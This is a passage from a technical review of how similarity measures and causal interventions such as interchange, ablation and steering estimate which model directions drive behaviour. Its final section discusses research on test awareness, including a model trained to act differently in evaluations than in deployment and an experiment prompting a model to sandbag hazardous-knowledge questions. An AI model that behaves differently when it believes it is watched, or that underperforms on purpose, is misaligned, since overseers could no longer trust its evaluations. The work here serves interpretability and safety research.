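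They applied this to the claim that larger models converge on a common representation, even between language and images, using 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. Before calibration, the language models' linear CKA with the vision models had a correlation of 0.86 with their ability. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45. A measure of the overlap between two models' ten nearest neighbours for each example kept its correlation of about 0.85. The global trend is much weaker than it looked, but it hasn't disappeared.

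The shuffle is valid only if prompts are interchangeable, and prompts built from the same template aren't. With matched pairs, the researcher should again swap labels only within pairs. Calibration also changes only the zero point, so a calibrated CKA of 0.20 still can't be read as 20% of any quantity.

### When geometry and function come apart

Even without sampling error, a similarity score may be a poor guide to what two networks do. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out exactly for two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂W₁x. As in Cain's digit classifier, an invertible matrix Q can change the hidden activations while the next layer undoes the change.

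In the two-by-two example, if Q stretches the framing axis threefold, the squared distances for framing and format both become 9, and framing's share rises from 10% to 50%, even though the network behaves exactly as before. Conversely, changing W₂ alone changes the network's function but leaves its hidden activations identical, so RSA and CKA between the old and new versions are both 1.

A nonlinear network's hidden activations can also change without changing its predicted labels. The same study trained a network on handwritten digits, then adjusted it until the hidden activations for 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels for the training set stayed the same.

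Training may rule out most of these strange solutions. Braun and colleagues proved that if a linear network has to withstand small random changes to its weights, the best solutions all have the same table of similarities between examples, which the task determines. Having to withstand noise in the inputs doesn't have this effect. RSA can therefore reflect function in networks that have to withstand changes to their weights, but nobody has shown that this holds for the middle layers of a large language model.

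The elephants are an extreme case, but these measures also missed a milder manipulation. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained 20 digit classifiers normally and 20 with an added penalty that pushed each hidden neuron to specialise in one digit. Both groups classified about 98.5% of images correctly. The average CKA between normal and specialised networks was 0.976, the same as between pairs of normal networks. RSA was 0.961 between the two groups and 0.958 among the normal networks.

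Other measurements did differ. A score for how the neurons' response patterns were organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502, and accuracy on heavily blurred images fell from 31.8% to 28.2%. The drop in accuracy is small, so these results are stronger evidence about internal organisation than about behaviour. Bertram and colleagues conclude that their results limit the conclusions RSA and CKA can support but don't invalidate the methods.

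#### How later layers use the activations

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, examined a related gap, between what two tasks' activations look like and how training on each task would change the output layer. For one example, the gradient of the output weights combines the activation a with the error e, the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities. The inner product of two such gradients is

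(a·a′)(e·e′).

If two tasks share no labels, and each prediction covers only its own task's labels, the error vectors have no nonzero entries in common. Their dot product e·e′ is then 0, so the updates are perpendicular even when the activations are identical. Measures calculated from activations alone, including CKA, RSA and SVCCA, cannot detect this.

Comparing activations alone can fail to predict which source task will transfer best to a target task, as Sweeney showed in a language-model experiment. All tasks used the same fixed prompt prefix and differed only in the words that served as labels, so their activations were the same. Activation similarity picked the best source 20% of the time, which is chance, while a method that also used the errors picked it 66.7% of the time. Sweeney built this case to isolate the problem and found activation similarity competitive on more natural changes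 of domain.

The theorem concerns training updates to the output layer, not the behaviour of a finished model, but the reason it holds applies more widely. Two models could have identical activations at layer 16 on the test prompts, giving a CKA of 1 at that layer, and one could still refuse more often because its later layers use those activations differently.

### What is compared matters more than the measure

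Khaous and Wisniewski argue that the choice of conditions has a larger effect than the choice of method, although much of the debate is about the method. They tested this on vowels, where there is an independent standard for how the conditions should be arranged. Phoneticians place vowels on a plane using two resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, which standard signal processing can extract from a recording. Each representation can then be compared with the distances between vowels on that plane.

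Models pre-trained on audio matched the reference better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545 on the RSA scale. Khaous and Wisniewski recalculated this gap for 500 random selections of vowels at each of six sizes. With five vowels, two random selections gave gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the original gap. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 changed the gap by only 0.005.

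The choice of measure made less difference. RSA, CKA and a third method that rotates one set of activations onto the other ranked the 27 representations in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Some of that agreement arises because the 27 include untrained networks, which any reasonable measure would rank near the bottom. Without them, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.91.

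Merging categories also helped weak representations more than strong ones. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged 28 English vowel categories into 12, average scores tended to rise across representations, but the weakest six gained 0.12 and the strongest six only 0.03. One strong model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224.

These figures are for vowels, and the random selections include some that no phonetician would choose, but restricting them to realistic spreads removed only a fifth of the effect. Researchers studying test awareness similarly have to decide which prompts count as tests and whether to average all benchmarks into one condition. Format strongly affected Devbunova's probe, so two researchers who chose different test prompts could get very different distance matrices from the same model.

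### Comparing the information that is available

The strongest defence of these measures is that they compare what a reader could extract from two sets of activations, whether or not the network's later layers extract it, while their critics test something different.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define functional similarity in terms of usable information, which is the reduction in prediction error that a limited family of predictors, such as linear probes, can achieve using the activations. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about it to the other. Two representations that contain the same information about the input also contain the same information about every label the input determines.

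Representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary, because two models can keep the same information about a task and discard different irrelevant details. "Functional similarity" here refers to what a new probe can read from the activations, not to the models' outputs. The linear networks with identical hidden activations and different outputs fit this claim, because a new probe can read the same information from each.

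The practical test of similarity is stitching, which trains a small layer to connect one model's activations to the later layers of another and measures how well the combination performs. Almudévar and Ortega show that stitching has to work in both directions. A layer's input can always replace its output, since the layer itself can serve as the connection, but the reverse can fail because the output may have lost information from the input.

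The choice of measure may matter less for capable networks. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider two networks whose activations match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers. They prove that if the task is hard enough that the networks need every neuron's nonlinearity, the individual neurons must also match, apart from their scale. The theorem assumes layers that apply a function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately, so it doesn't cover the residual stream of a language model. Even where the theorem applies, CKA can be low because each neuron can have its own scale. For example, multiplying one of 100 independent, equal-variance coordinates by ten gives a CKA of only 0.20 with the original representation.

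#### Choosing one label instead of averaging over all of them

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains that CCA and CKA both measure how well the outputs of linear decoders trained on two models agree. Each model gets the best linear decoder for the same set of target values, one per prompt. The agreement is then averaged over random targets that are uncorrelated between prompts. Suitably scaled, this average equals linear CKA if the decoders are penalised for large weights, and the average squared canonical correlation if they are penalised for large outputs.

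That supports using CKA to compare models in general, but it also shows why CKA is so uninformative about a single concept. The average covers every possible way of labelling the prompts, and test versus deployment is only one of them.

Harvey and colleagues suggest fixing the target instead when researchers have a specific hypothesis. With the test label as the target, the decoder's direction is w ∝ G⁻¹Xᵀy, where the matrix G sets the penalty. Since Xᵀy is proportional to Δ, the CKA penalty gives the difference of means and the CCA penalty gives Fisher's discriminant. Comparing two models then reduces to correlating their scores on the same prompts, with each model scored along its own direction.

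The two models' scores will be highly correlated whenever both models separate test prompts from deployment prompts. If each model's scores have a correlation of 0.93 with the label and are otherwise unrelated, they will have a correlation of 0.86 with each other. Calculating the correlation separately within the test prompts and within the deployment prompts removes this effect and shows whether the two models rate the same prompts as unusually test-like.

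## Measuring the share of behaviour by intervening on the model

To find out how much of a behavioural difference depends on a direction, a researcher has to change the model's state along that direction and measure the output, because similarity scores can't show this.

### Swapping states between two runs

The measurement needs a matched pair of prompts, one test and one deployment, and a number z that describes the output. For refusals, z could be the log odds of refusing, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a refusal to the probability of an answer. The total effect T is z on the test prompt minus z on the deployment prompt.

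Let h₀ and h₁ be the deployment and test activations at one layer and token position, so that Δ = h₁ − h₀. A whole-state interchange runs the deployment prompt but replaces h₀ with h₁. An interchange along a direction u replaces h₀ with

h₀ + (u·Δ)u,

which gives the component along u its test value and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. For a subspace, the new state is h₀ + PΔ. The effect share is the resulting change in z divided by a reference, either T or the effect G of the whole-state interchange.

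The choice of reference can change the measured share a lot. For example, if T is 1 and a direction moves z by 0.2 while the whole state at that site moves it by 0.25, the direction accounts for 80% of the site's effect but 20% of the total.

G equals T if the swap covers every route to the output. Swapping all token positions in one layer does this when the prompts have equal length, and so does swapping the last activation before the output. For a swap at a single position in a middle layer, G is usually smaller than T, because later layers still use the activations at the other positions from the deployment run. G can also be larger than T. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, swapped the states at two words of a movie review in Pythia-410m and moved the output by about 120% of T.

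### The first-order rule

When the change in state is small, z responds to it almost linearly. Let w be the output gradient, which lists how fast z changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. Replacing the whole state adds Δ and changes z by w·Δ. An interchange along u adds (u·Δ)u, so it changes z by

(w·u)(u·Δ).

The first factor is how sensitive the output is to movement along u, and the second is how far the state moves along u. A projection share uses only the second factor.

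With Δ = (3, 4, 0) and u = (1, 0, 0), the projection share is 36% whatever the gradient. The effect share, here relative to the whole state, can be almost anything:

| Output gradient w | Effect of the whole state | Effect along u | Effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| (2, 1, 0) | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| (2, −1, 0) | 2 | 6 | 300% |

The 300% is correct. In that row the second coordinate contributes −4, so the two coordinates have shares of 300% and −200%, which add up to 100%.

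Shares of directions that aren't perpendicular don't add up this way. An interchange along Δ replaces the whole state, so its share is 100%. The gradient direction also has a share of 100%, since (w·w)(w·Δ)/‖w‖² = w·Δ, even if it is 80° from Δ and its projection share is only 3%.

### Learned directions that exceed the whole state

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains its subspace directly on the effects of such interchanges. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, used it on a model that labelled sentences such as "The coffee is warm" and "The welcome is warm" as literal or metaphoric. They trained a 16-dimensional subspace at the full stop to raise the desired label's score as far as possible above the other label's. Intervening on this subspace in Llama-3.1-8B reversed the label in 79% of examples.

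Intervening on a direction trained this way often changes the output more than intervening on the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of such methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state interchange. Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated whether the larger effect comes from the network or the training method.

Their starting point is the additivity in the table above. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state, however one chooses the parts. A part therefore exceeds the whole exactly when the rest moves the output back. For one pair of prompts, the largest effect any direction can have is

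½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖),

and the best direction lies halfway between w and Δ. This maximum exceeds w·Δ unless w and Δ point the same way. In the last row of the table it is 6.6, or 330% of the whole-state effect.

One direction usually has to serve many pairs. Its average effect is then uᵀMu, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) over the pairs. The whole-state effect is the sum of M's eigenvalues, and the largest effect of a single direction is the largest eigenvalue. If all pairs have the same gradient direction, and θ is the angle between it and the average change in state, the maximum as a multiple of the whole-state effect is

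½(1 + 1/cos θ).

On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output, for which the formula gives a maximum of 3.3. A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will push a direction towards that maximum, whether or not the direction represents the concept better.

#### Changing only the training objective

In the running example, Qwen2.5-0.5B predicts "great" or "terrible" from a movie review. Intervening on the whole state at the last activation before the output changes the log odds by exactly T. Intervening on a direction trained by DAS with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, changed them by 2.98T.

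Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS with different losses from the same random starting directions, in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Training with cross-entropy gave an effect above T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. With a squared-error loss aimed at T, the effect ended a median of 3.0% away from T. Only the loss differed, so this is strong evidence that the loss causes most of the excess over T.

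The whole-state effect could also look small if a second feature changes along with the concept and has the opposite effect. A test of this used sentence pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Cross-entropy still produced an effect above T in all 84 cases.

In six smaller models, the direction learned by DAS moved the output more than the whole state did at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At the review's verb in layer 10 of the running example, the whole state moved the output by 0.09T and the learned direction moved it by 0.86T. Most of that difference arose because the learned direction made the last position attend more to the verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention at its values from the unmodified run, the direction's effect fell to 0.09T.

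At 4,300 sites, the learned direction changed the output even though the whole state had no significant positive effect. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 0.04T. The difference of means is not trained on the output, and its effect stayed close to the whole-state effect at most sites. This makes it safer than a DAS direction for measuring an effect share.

#### A check for reported effects

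Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site, with an interval. Inside the network, also measure what the site adds when swapped together with another part of the same layer, and use the larger value.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
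3. If the learned effect is clearly above zero but the whole-state effect isn't, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also advise repeating the intervention with attention held fixed, to see how the effect reaches the output.

The check takes only a few runs per pair and works for a direction from any source. But it can miss effects that depend on three or more parts of a layer acting together, and a ratio below 1 doesn't show that the direction represents the right concept. The experiments tested only interchange on base models, so the figures don't apply to steering or ablation.

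### The subspace-patching illusion

An interchange can also change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it comes from the third coordinate. The first coordinate is disconnected, because it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

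Swapping in the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a second run with input x′ adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two coordinates, so the output becomes x + 2(x′ − x)/2 = x′. The swap has its full intended effect without changing the coordinate that carries the signal, because it uses variation in the disconnected coordinate to activate the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The prompt says that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave something to someone, and the model has to predict the name Mary. They trained a direction for the order of the names in an MLP layer, a component that processes each token position separately. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. Swapping the layer's activation only along the direction reduced the log odds favouring the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the whole activation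 increased them by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction was only 13.5%.

They found such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices. They therefore expect to find one in nearly every MLP layer that lies between two components exchanging information, and think it unlikely that all these layers take part in the task.

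In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Natural activations usually vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can include an ignored part. In the toy network, the direction of the third coordinate carries the signal, yet it keeps only 20% of its effect when its ignored part is removed.

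The same calculation leaves the misleading direction with 40%, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues add that rescaling the remainder to length one would make the loss larger, but it restores both effects to 100%, because both remainders then point along the output gradient. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the directions in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

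Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own experiments, a direction in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, and the MLP direction again changed about 4%.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements but disagree about what to call them. The whole-state result of −8% matters most for an effect share. It means the layer as a whole passes on none of the intended change, so the 46.7% can't be a share of the model's own behaviour.

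However, comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state doesn't detect every such case. In the toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. In GPT-2's residual stream, a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful reduced the log odds by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% for the whole state. We therefore need separate evidence for the size of an effect and the route it takes.

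### Interchange, ablation and steering

Researchers also remove a direction (ablation) or push the state along it by a chosen amount α (steering). To first order, the three interventions differ only in how far they move the state:

| Intervention | New state | Change in z |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | h₀ + (u·Δ)u | (w·u)(u·Δ) |
| Ablation | h − (u·h)u | −(w·u)(u·h) |
| Steering | h + αu | α(w·u) |

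Suppose w·u is 2, and the component along u is 20 on the deployment prompt and 23 on the test prompt. An interchange raises z by 6. Ablation lowers z by 40 on the deployment prompt and 46 on the test prompt, mostly by removing the part of the component that both prompts share. Steering raises z by 20 when α = 10 and by 200 when α = 100.

Only the interchange uses how much the model's state actually differs between the conditions. Ablation can give the same information if the researcher applies it in both conditions and measures how much the gap between them shrinks, which here is 46 − 40 = 6. The change in a single condition doesn't measure a share of the difference.

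#### Necessity and sufficiency

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses steering to test whether directions are sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation as evidence that they are necessary for it. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two signals exceeds 1, and each signal is 2 on test prompts and 0 on deployment prompts. Copying either signal into a deployment run causes a refusal, so each is sufficient. If either is removed from a test run, the model still refuses, so neither is necessary. If the threshold is 3 instead, each signal is necessary and neither is sufficient.

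*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified model. The effect of copying a component depends on how much the component differs between the two inputs, while the effect of removing it depends on its value on the receiving input. Without further assumptions, neither effect limits the size of the other.

A researcher can use an interchange to test sufficiency by putting the test value into the deployment run, and necessity by putting the deployment value into the test run. If the two results differ a lot, the signals probably interact, and a single percentage will not show that.

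#### Dose

Adding a large enough steering vector can change a model's behaviour even if its activations barely vary along that direction in normal use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested steering vectors much longer than the model's natural changes in activation. When the vectors were only as long as those natural changes, their effect was close to zero.

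The long vectors weren't always specific to the target task either. In Qwen, the vector for that task had a normalised effect of 0.544. At the same length, a random vector had an effect of 0.175, but a vector for an unrelated task reached 0.665, so a random vector was too weak a control. In Llama, none of the alternative directions exceeded 0.085.

#### Unnatural states

An interchange along one direction combines a test value in that direction with deployment values everywhere else, a combination the model may never produce on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common interventions push states outside their natural range. This is harmless if the deviation doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate routes that are normally inactive.

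*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that the distance between the new state and natural ones grows in both cases, so measuring it can't tell them apart. Small edits aren't automatically safe either, since the change an interchange makes is never longer than Δ, and it still produced the unusual attention in Tanyel and Ayvaz's example.

#### Later layers that compensate

When an intervention removes a signal, later components can partly replace it. GPT-2 Small, for example, has backup attention heads that take over when others stop working. When this happens, an ablation understates how much the model normally relies on the signal. Later layers may also recalculate the original value from token positions that the researcher did not change, which weakens the effect of an interchange at a single site.

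Repeating the intervention at several layers counters this, but the effect then comes from a set of directions, one per layer. Researchers should therefore report it as a joint share, not as the share of a single direction.

### Controls of matched size

A control direction has to move the state about as much as the direction under study, and random directions usually move it too little. In 4,096 dimensions, an interchange along a random direction typically moves the state by less than 2% of the length of Δ, compared with 60% for a direction with a projection share of 36%.

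A fairer control has the same projection share. If c² is the projection share of u, one can build

v = c Δ/‖Δ‖ + √(1 − c²) r,

where r is a random unit vector perpendicular to Δ. The average first-order effect of these controls is c²(w·Δ), because the contributions of r average to zero. Their average effect share relative to the whole state is therefore the projection share itself.

The projection share is therefore a useful baseline. In the earlier example, a direction with a projection share of 36% accounts for more of the behaviour than that share predicts if its effect share is 60%, and less if it is 30%. With 4,096 dimensions and an angle of 80° between w and Δ, the controls' effect shares would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Drawing r from the within-condition covariance would usually increase that spread and make the test stricter.

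For ablation, the control should remove the same average squared length, as Shao and colleagues' controls do. For steering, it should produce side effects of the same size, measured, for example, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence on neutral text, which Sadeghi and Becker held fixed.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared difference-of-means steering with three controls: random vectors of equal length, vectors fitted to shuffled labels, and vectors with the same divergence on unrelated prompts. Over 109 settings, the difference-of-means vectors had a mean effect of 0.124 in the intended direction, while all three controls were near zero. The averages are convincing, but each control had only 20 sampled directions per setting, so its estimated 97.5th percentile is roughly the largest of 20 values.

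### Context against memory

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) calculated a mediated proportion, the share of an effect that passes through a chosen intermediate quantity. Their prompts presented a false claim, such as that grass is purple, as either a definite fact or an unverified rumour, and then asked for the colour. Qwen2.5-7B followed the false claim in 90% of cases when it was presented as fact and 14% when it was presented as rumour.

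Shih and colleagues calculated an authority direction as the difference of means on a separate set of prompts whose claims were true. They then swapped the component along this direction between matched prompts with false claims, at eight layers and both ways. The swap closed 68% of the behavioural gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B.

These percentages add the two directions of exchange together, so a complete transfer would score 200%. The effect shares are half as large, about 34%, 28% and 15%. Shih and colleagues also report these halved figures, as a mediation index. Each share is for eight directions jointly, one at each layer.

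The direction's role would have seemed much larger if measured by steering. Subtracting three times the mean difference at a single layer cut Qwen's rate of following definite claims from 90% to 6%, a drop equal to 110% of the original gap.

The authority direction clearly outperformed its controls in Qwen, where its mediation index was 0.35 and no covariance-matched control exceeded 0.049. In Llama and OLMo, its effect was 2.9 and 2.2 times that of the best covariance-matched control, but only slightly larger than that of another kind of control that followed the spread of the activations more closely. Both kinds of control were perpendicular to the authority direction, which is a difference of means, so they contained little of the average change between conditions. They probably moved the model's state too little to provide a demanding comparison.

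#### Adding more directions

Shih and colleagues then tested subspaces of one to four dimensions per layer in Qwen, on 24 subjects they hadn't used to fit the subspaces. The first dimension was the authority direction, and the others came from differences between conflict prompts.

| Dimensions per layer | Mediated proportion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.326 |
| 2 | 0.691 |
| 3 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.836 |

Two dimensions recovered 0.827 of the effect of four (interval 0.754 to 0.900), but this isn't good evidence for a two-dimensional representation of authority because the subspaces failed their specificity controls. When Shih and colleagues shuffled the authority labels and rebuilt the subspaces, all 99 two-dimensional versions and 66 of 99 four-dimensional versions did at least as well as their real counterparts. The added dimensions influence the model's answers, but correct authority labels weren't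 needed to find them.

The 0.827 is also a ratio between the mediated proportions of two interventions. It would be the same if those proportions were 0.0691 and 0.0836, so it doesn't measure how much of the behavioural gap remains unexplained.

#### What carries over to another task

In a second task, the materials task, prompts made false claims about what objects are made of. Directions fitted to this task closed 57% of its authority gap. The directions from the colour task closed 9%, so they were mostly not reusable. The component values were reusable, since copying them from colour prompts along the materials directions closed 68% of the gap.

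Good detection didn't predict transfer either. An authority direction imported between facts about countries and facts about US states had an AUROC of at least 0.995, but an interchange along it had an effect of at most 0.038 at any single layer, compared with authority gaps of 0.45 and 0.49. Shih and colleagues didn't repeat that interchange over several layers at once, so a joint effect remains possible.

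### Confidence and abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used a statistical mediation analysis instead of an interchange. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and steered it with the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering to 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering.

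They then used regressions to divide this effect between two measured quantities: the shift in probability from abstaining to the best real answer, and a change in decision policy, meaning how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. Each unit of steering changed the log odds of abstaining by −0.82 in total, with −0.55 (67.1%) through the probability shift and −0.22 (26.2%) through policy. A direct effect of −0.32 remained.

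These three parts add up to −1.09, about a third more than the total. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the logistic model. Its coefficients tend to grow when we add variables that help predict the outcome, so the paths and the total are on different scales. If we divide by the sum of the paths instead, the share of the probability shift falls from 67% to 50%.

The larger problem is that this mediator is almost the same thing as the outcome. The model picks its most probable option, so it abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than the best real answer. The mediator measures the change in that comparison. Given the starting probabilities, this change determines the choice, so the mediator will almost inevitably appear to mediate most of the effect.

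The steering results are still good evidence that the vector influences abstention. But the 67.1% is the share of steering's effect attributed to a quantity calculated from the output. It doesn't measure how much of a natural difference in abstention is mediated by an internal direction.

### From log odds to rates of behaviour

Even a correctly measured share of the log odds isn't a share of the behaviour rate, because the relationship between the two scales is nonlinear. The same change in log odds shifts a probability a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%.

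Even when a direction accounts for a fixed share of a change in log odds, its share of the change in percentage points depends on which condition one starts from. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, a change of −3.27 in log odds. A direction that accounts for exactly 67.1% of that change would lower the rate from 66.5% to about 18%, which is 81% of the total drop. Starting from 7.0% and going the other way, it would raise the rate to about 40%, which is 56% of the total.

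The share also depends on how the model's probabilities are turned into answers. Suppose switching to a test prompt raises the log odds of refusing from −4 to 1, and a direction accounts for 3 of those 5 units. Its share is 60% in log odds. If the model samples its answers, the switch raises the refusal rate from 1.8% to 73.1%, and the direction alone raises it to 26.9%, a share of 35%. If the model always picks the more probable answer, the direction alone causes no refusals, because it raises the log odds only to −1, which is still below zero.

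Wu and colleagues make the same point about the 46.7% in GPT-2. If an intervention lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes half of the log odds but changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues defend the log-odds measure because several components may each contribute part of a signal. If interventions on three components each removed half of the log odds, together they would reverse the answer, although none would alone. Log odds are therefore better for measuring each component's share of a mechanism, but an auditor who wants to know how often behaviour changes has to count the changed answers.

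Measuring the share for free-form answers requires generating complete responses. A researcher can copy components only at token positions that both runs share, and the two responses soon differ once the model starts writing. The interchange therefore has to take place in the prompt, after which the model writes freely. The direction's effect share is the change in the refusal rate caused by the interchange, divided by the change caused by switching the whole prompt.

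## Truth, test awareness, sycophancy and misalignment: where geometry and behaviour agree or part

Studies of truthfulness, test awareness, sycophancy and emergent misalignment usually remove a direction or push along it, instead of swapping its natural value between two conditions. They can therefore show that a direction affects behaviour, but they rarely give an effect share. Their results still allow a comparison of geometry with behaviour, and the mismatch between the two takes a different form in each of the four cases.

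### Truth: which parts of a probe direction affect the answer

Tiwari and colleagues tested the general truth direction t_G that Bürger and colleagues proposed. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to judge them incorrectly, and recorded the last prompt token's activation at layer 20. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing it changed the model's answer for 18.1% of statements, so the direction influences behaviour.

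To find which parts of the direction were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used the inner product of the probe direction with each feature's decoder vector. The second used the output gradient, which is how fast the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with the feature's coefficient. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but an overlap this small still means that the probe and the output mostly depend on different features.

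They then removed sets of 16 features and measured how many answers changed and how far the probe's score moved. One set contained the shared features, which ranked highly on both lists. They chose another set by each feature's actual contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how active the feature is as well as on its alignment with the probe direction.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
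|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Largest output gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

When Tiwari and colleagues removed 54 shared features, 27% of the model's answers changed, compared with about 6% for features that only the probe weights heavily and 1% for random ones. The gap was narrower on statements they hadn't used to rank the features, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes weren't a sign of general damage.

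Removing 16 of the shared features took away 5.7% of the activation's length on average (roughly 0.3% of its squared length), compared with 13.9% (roughly 1.9%) for the features best aligned with the probe. Yet removing the shared features changed twice as many answers, so a component's small share of an activation is poor evidence that it is unimportant. These are shares of the whole activation, not of the difference between true and false statements.

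A feature's alignment with the probe is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour because it ignores how active the feature is. Removing a feature that points exactly along the probe does nothing if its coefficient is zero. Removing the features with the largest actual contributions changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction, so the probe does contain useful information about behaviour, but its weights aren't enough by themselves.

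Even the features that a logistic regression probe weights most heavily are unstable. Tiwari and colleagues trained such probes with different penalties on large weights. All had a training accuracy of at least 98%, but the most heavily penalised probe and the unpenalised one shared only about four of their top 30 features.

Whether the shared features represent truth is less clear. Removing them changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so the intervention didn't make the model more honest. The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, which left few "False" answers to change; 12% of the "True" answers changed and 4% of the "False" ones. Tiwari and colleagues take the one-sided changes as a sign that the features carry evidence for "True", but a feature that simply promotes the word "True" would also have a large output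 gradient and produce this pattern. The experiment shows that part of the truth direction affects the answer in one layer of one model, but it doesn't separate a judgement of truth from a tendency to say "True".

### Test awareness: positive and null steering results

The clearest positive result comes from Hua, Qin and colleagues' *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2026). They trained a model to write type hints (notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds) more often in tests than in deployment. Adding a steering vector to the model's activations made it behave during tests as it would in deployment.

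Hua and colleagues built the vector from the original model, before this training, so it can't simply encode the newly trained behaviour. That behaviour must depend on something the original model already represented. This is good evidence that a test-awareness direction can control behaviour. It doesn't establish how much of an ordinary model's behavioural difference depends on such a direction, because they trained that dependence into their model.

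Nayan and colleagues got their null result by steering Gemma2-9B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at a single layer, which changed the models' AUROC at telling test transcripts from deployment ones by at most 0.017. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers changed how often harmful requests succeeded. Unlike random vectors, it also lowered the model's AUROC on the transcript task by up to 0.123 and, in a third task, made the model label every deployment prompt as a test.

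This contrast suggests that steering has to cover several layers, perhaps because later layers can restore a signal changed at only one layer. However, the single-layer and multi-layer experiments used different models, which could also explain the difference.

An informal experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tested whether steering along a direction that separates test from deployment prompts affects sandbagging. The direction was a difference of means over pairs of test and deployment prompts in matching formats, to avoid the format confound that Devbunova identified. At layer 12, it separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.90, even on wordings it hadn't been fitted to. The experimenter then prompted the model to underperform on 300 questions about hazardous knowledge and steered it along the direction. Accuracy differed by only 1.8 percentage points between the strongest steering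 one way and the strongest the other way, which was within the range for 24 random directions of the same length.

Layer 24 shows why the random directions were necessary. The direction there had an AUROC of about 0.99 on familiar wordings but only 0.64 on new ones. Steering along it changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but the change had the wrong sign, and steering along random directions changed accuracy just as much.

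The direction also failed to predict which questions the model would sandbag, with an AUROC of 0.54. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the labels were unreliable. The experiment's two methods for deciding whether the model had sandbagged a question agreed on only 82 of 153 questions.

#### Were the doses too weak?

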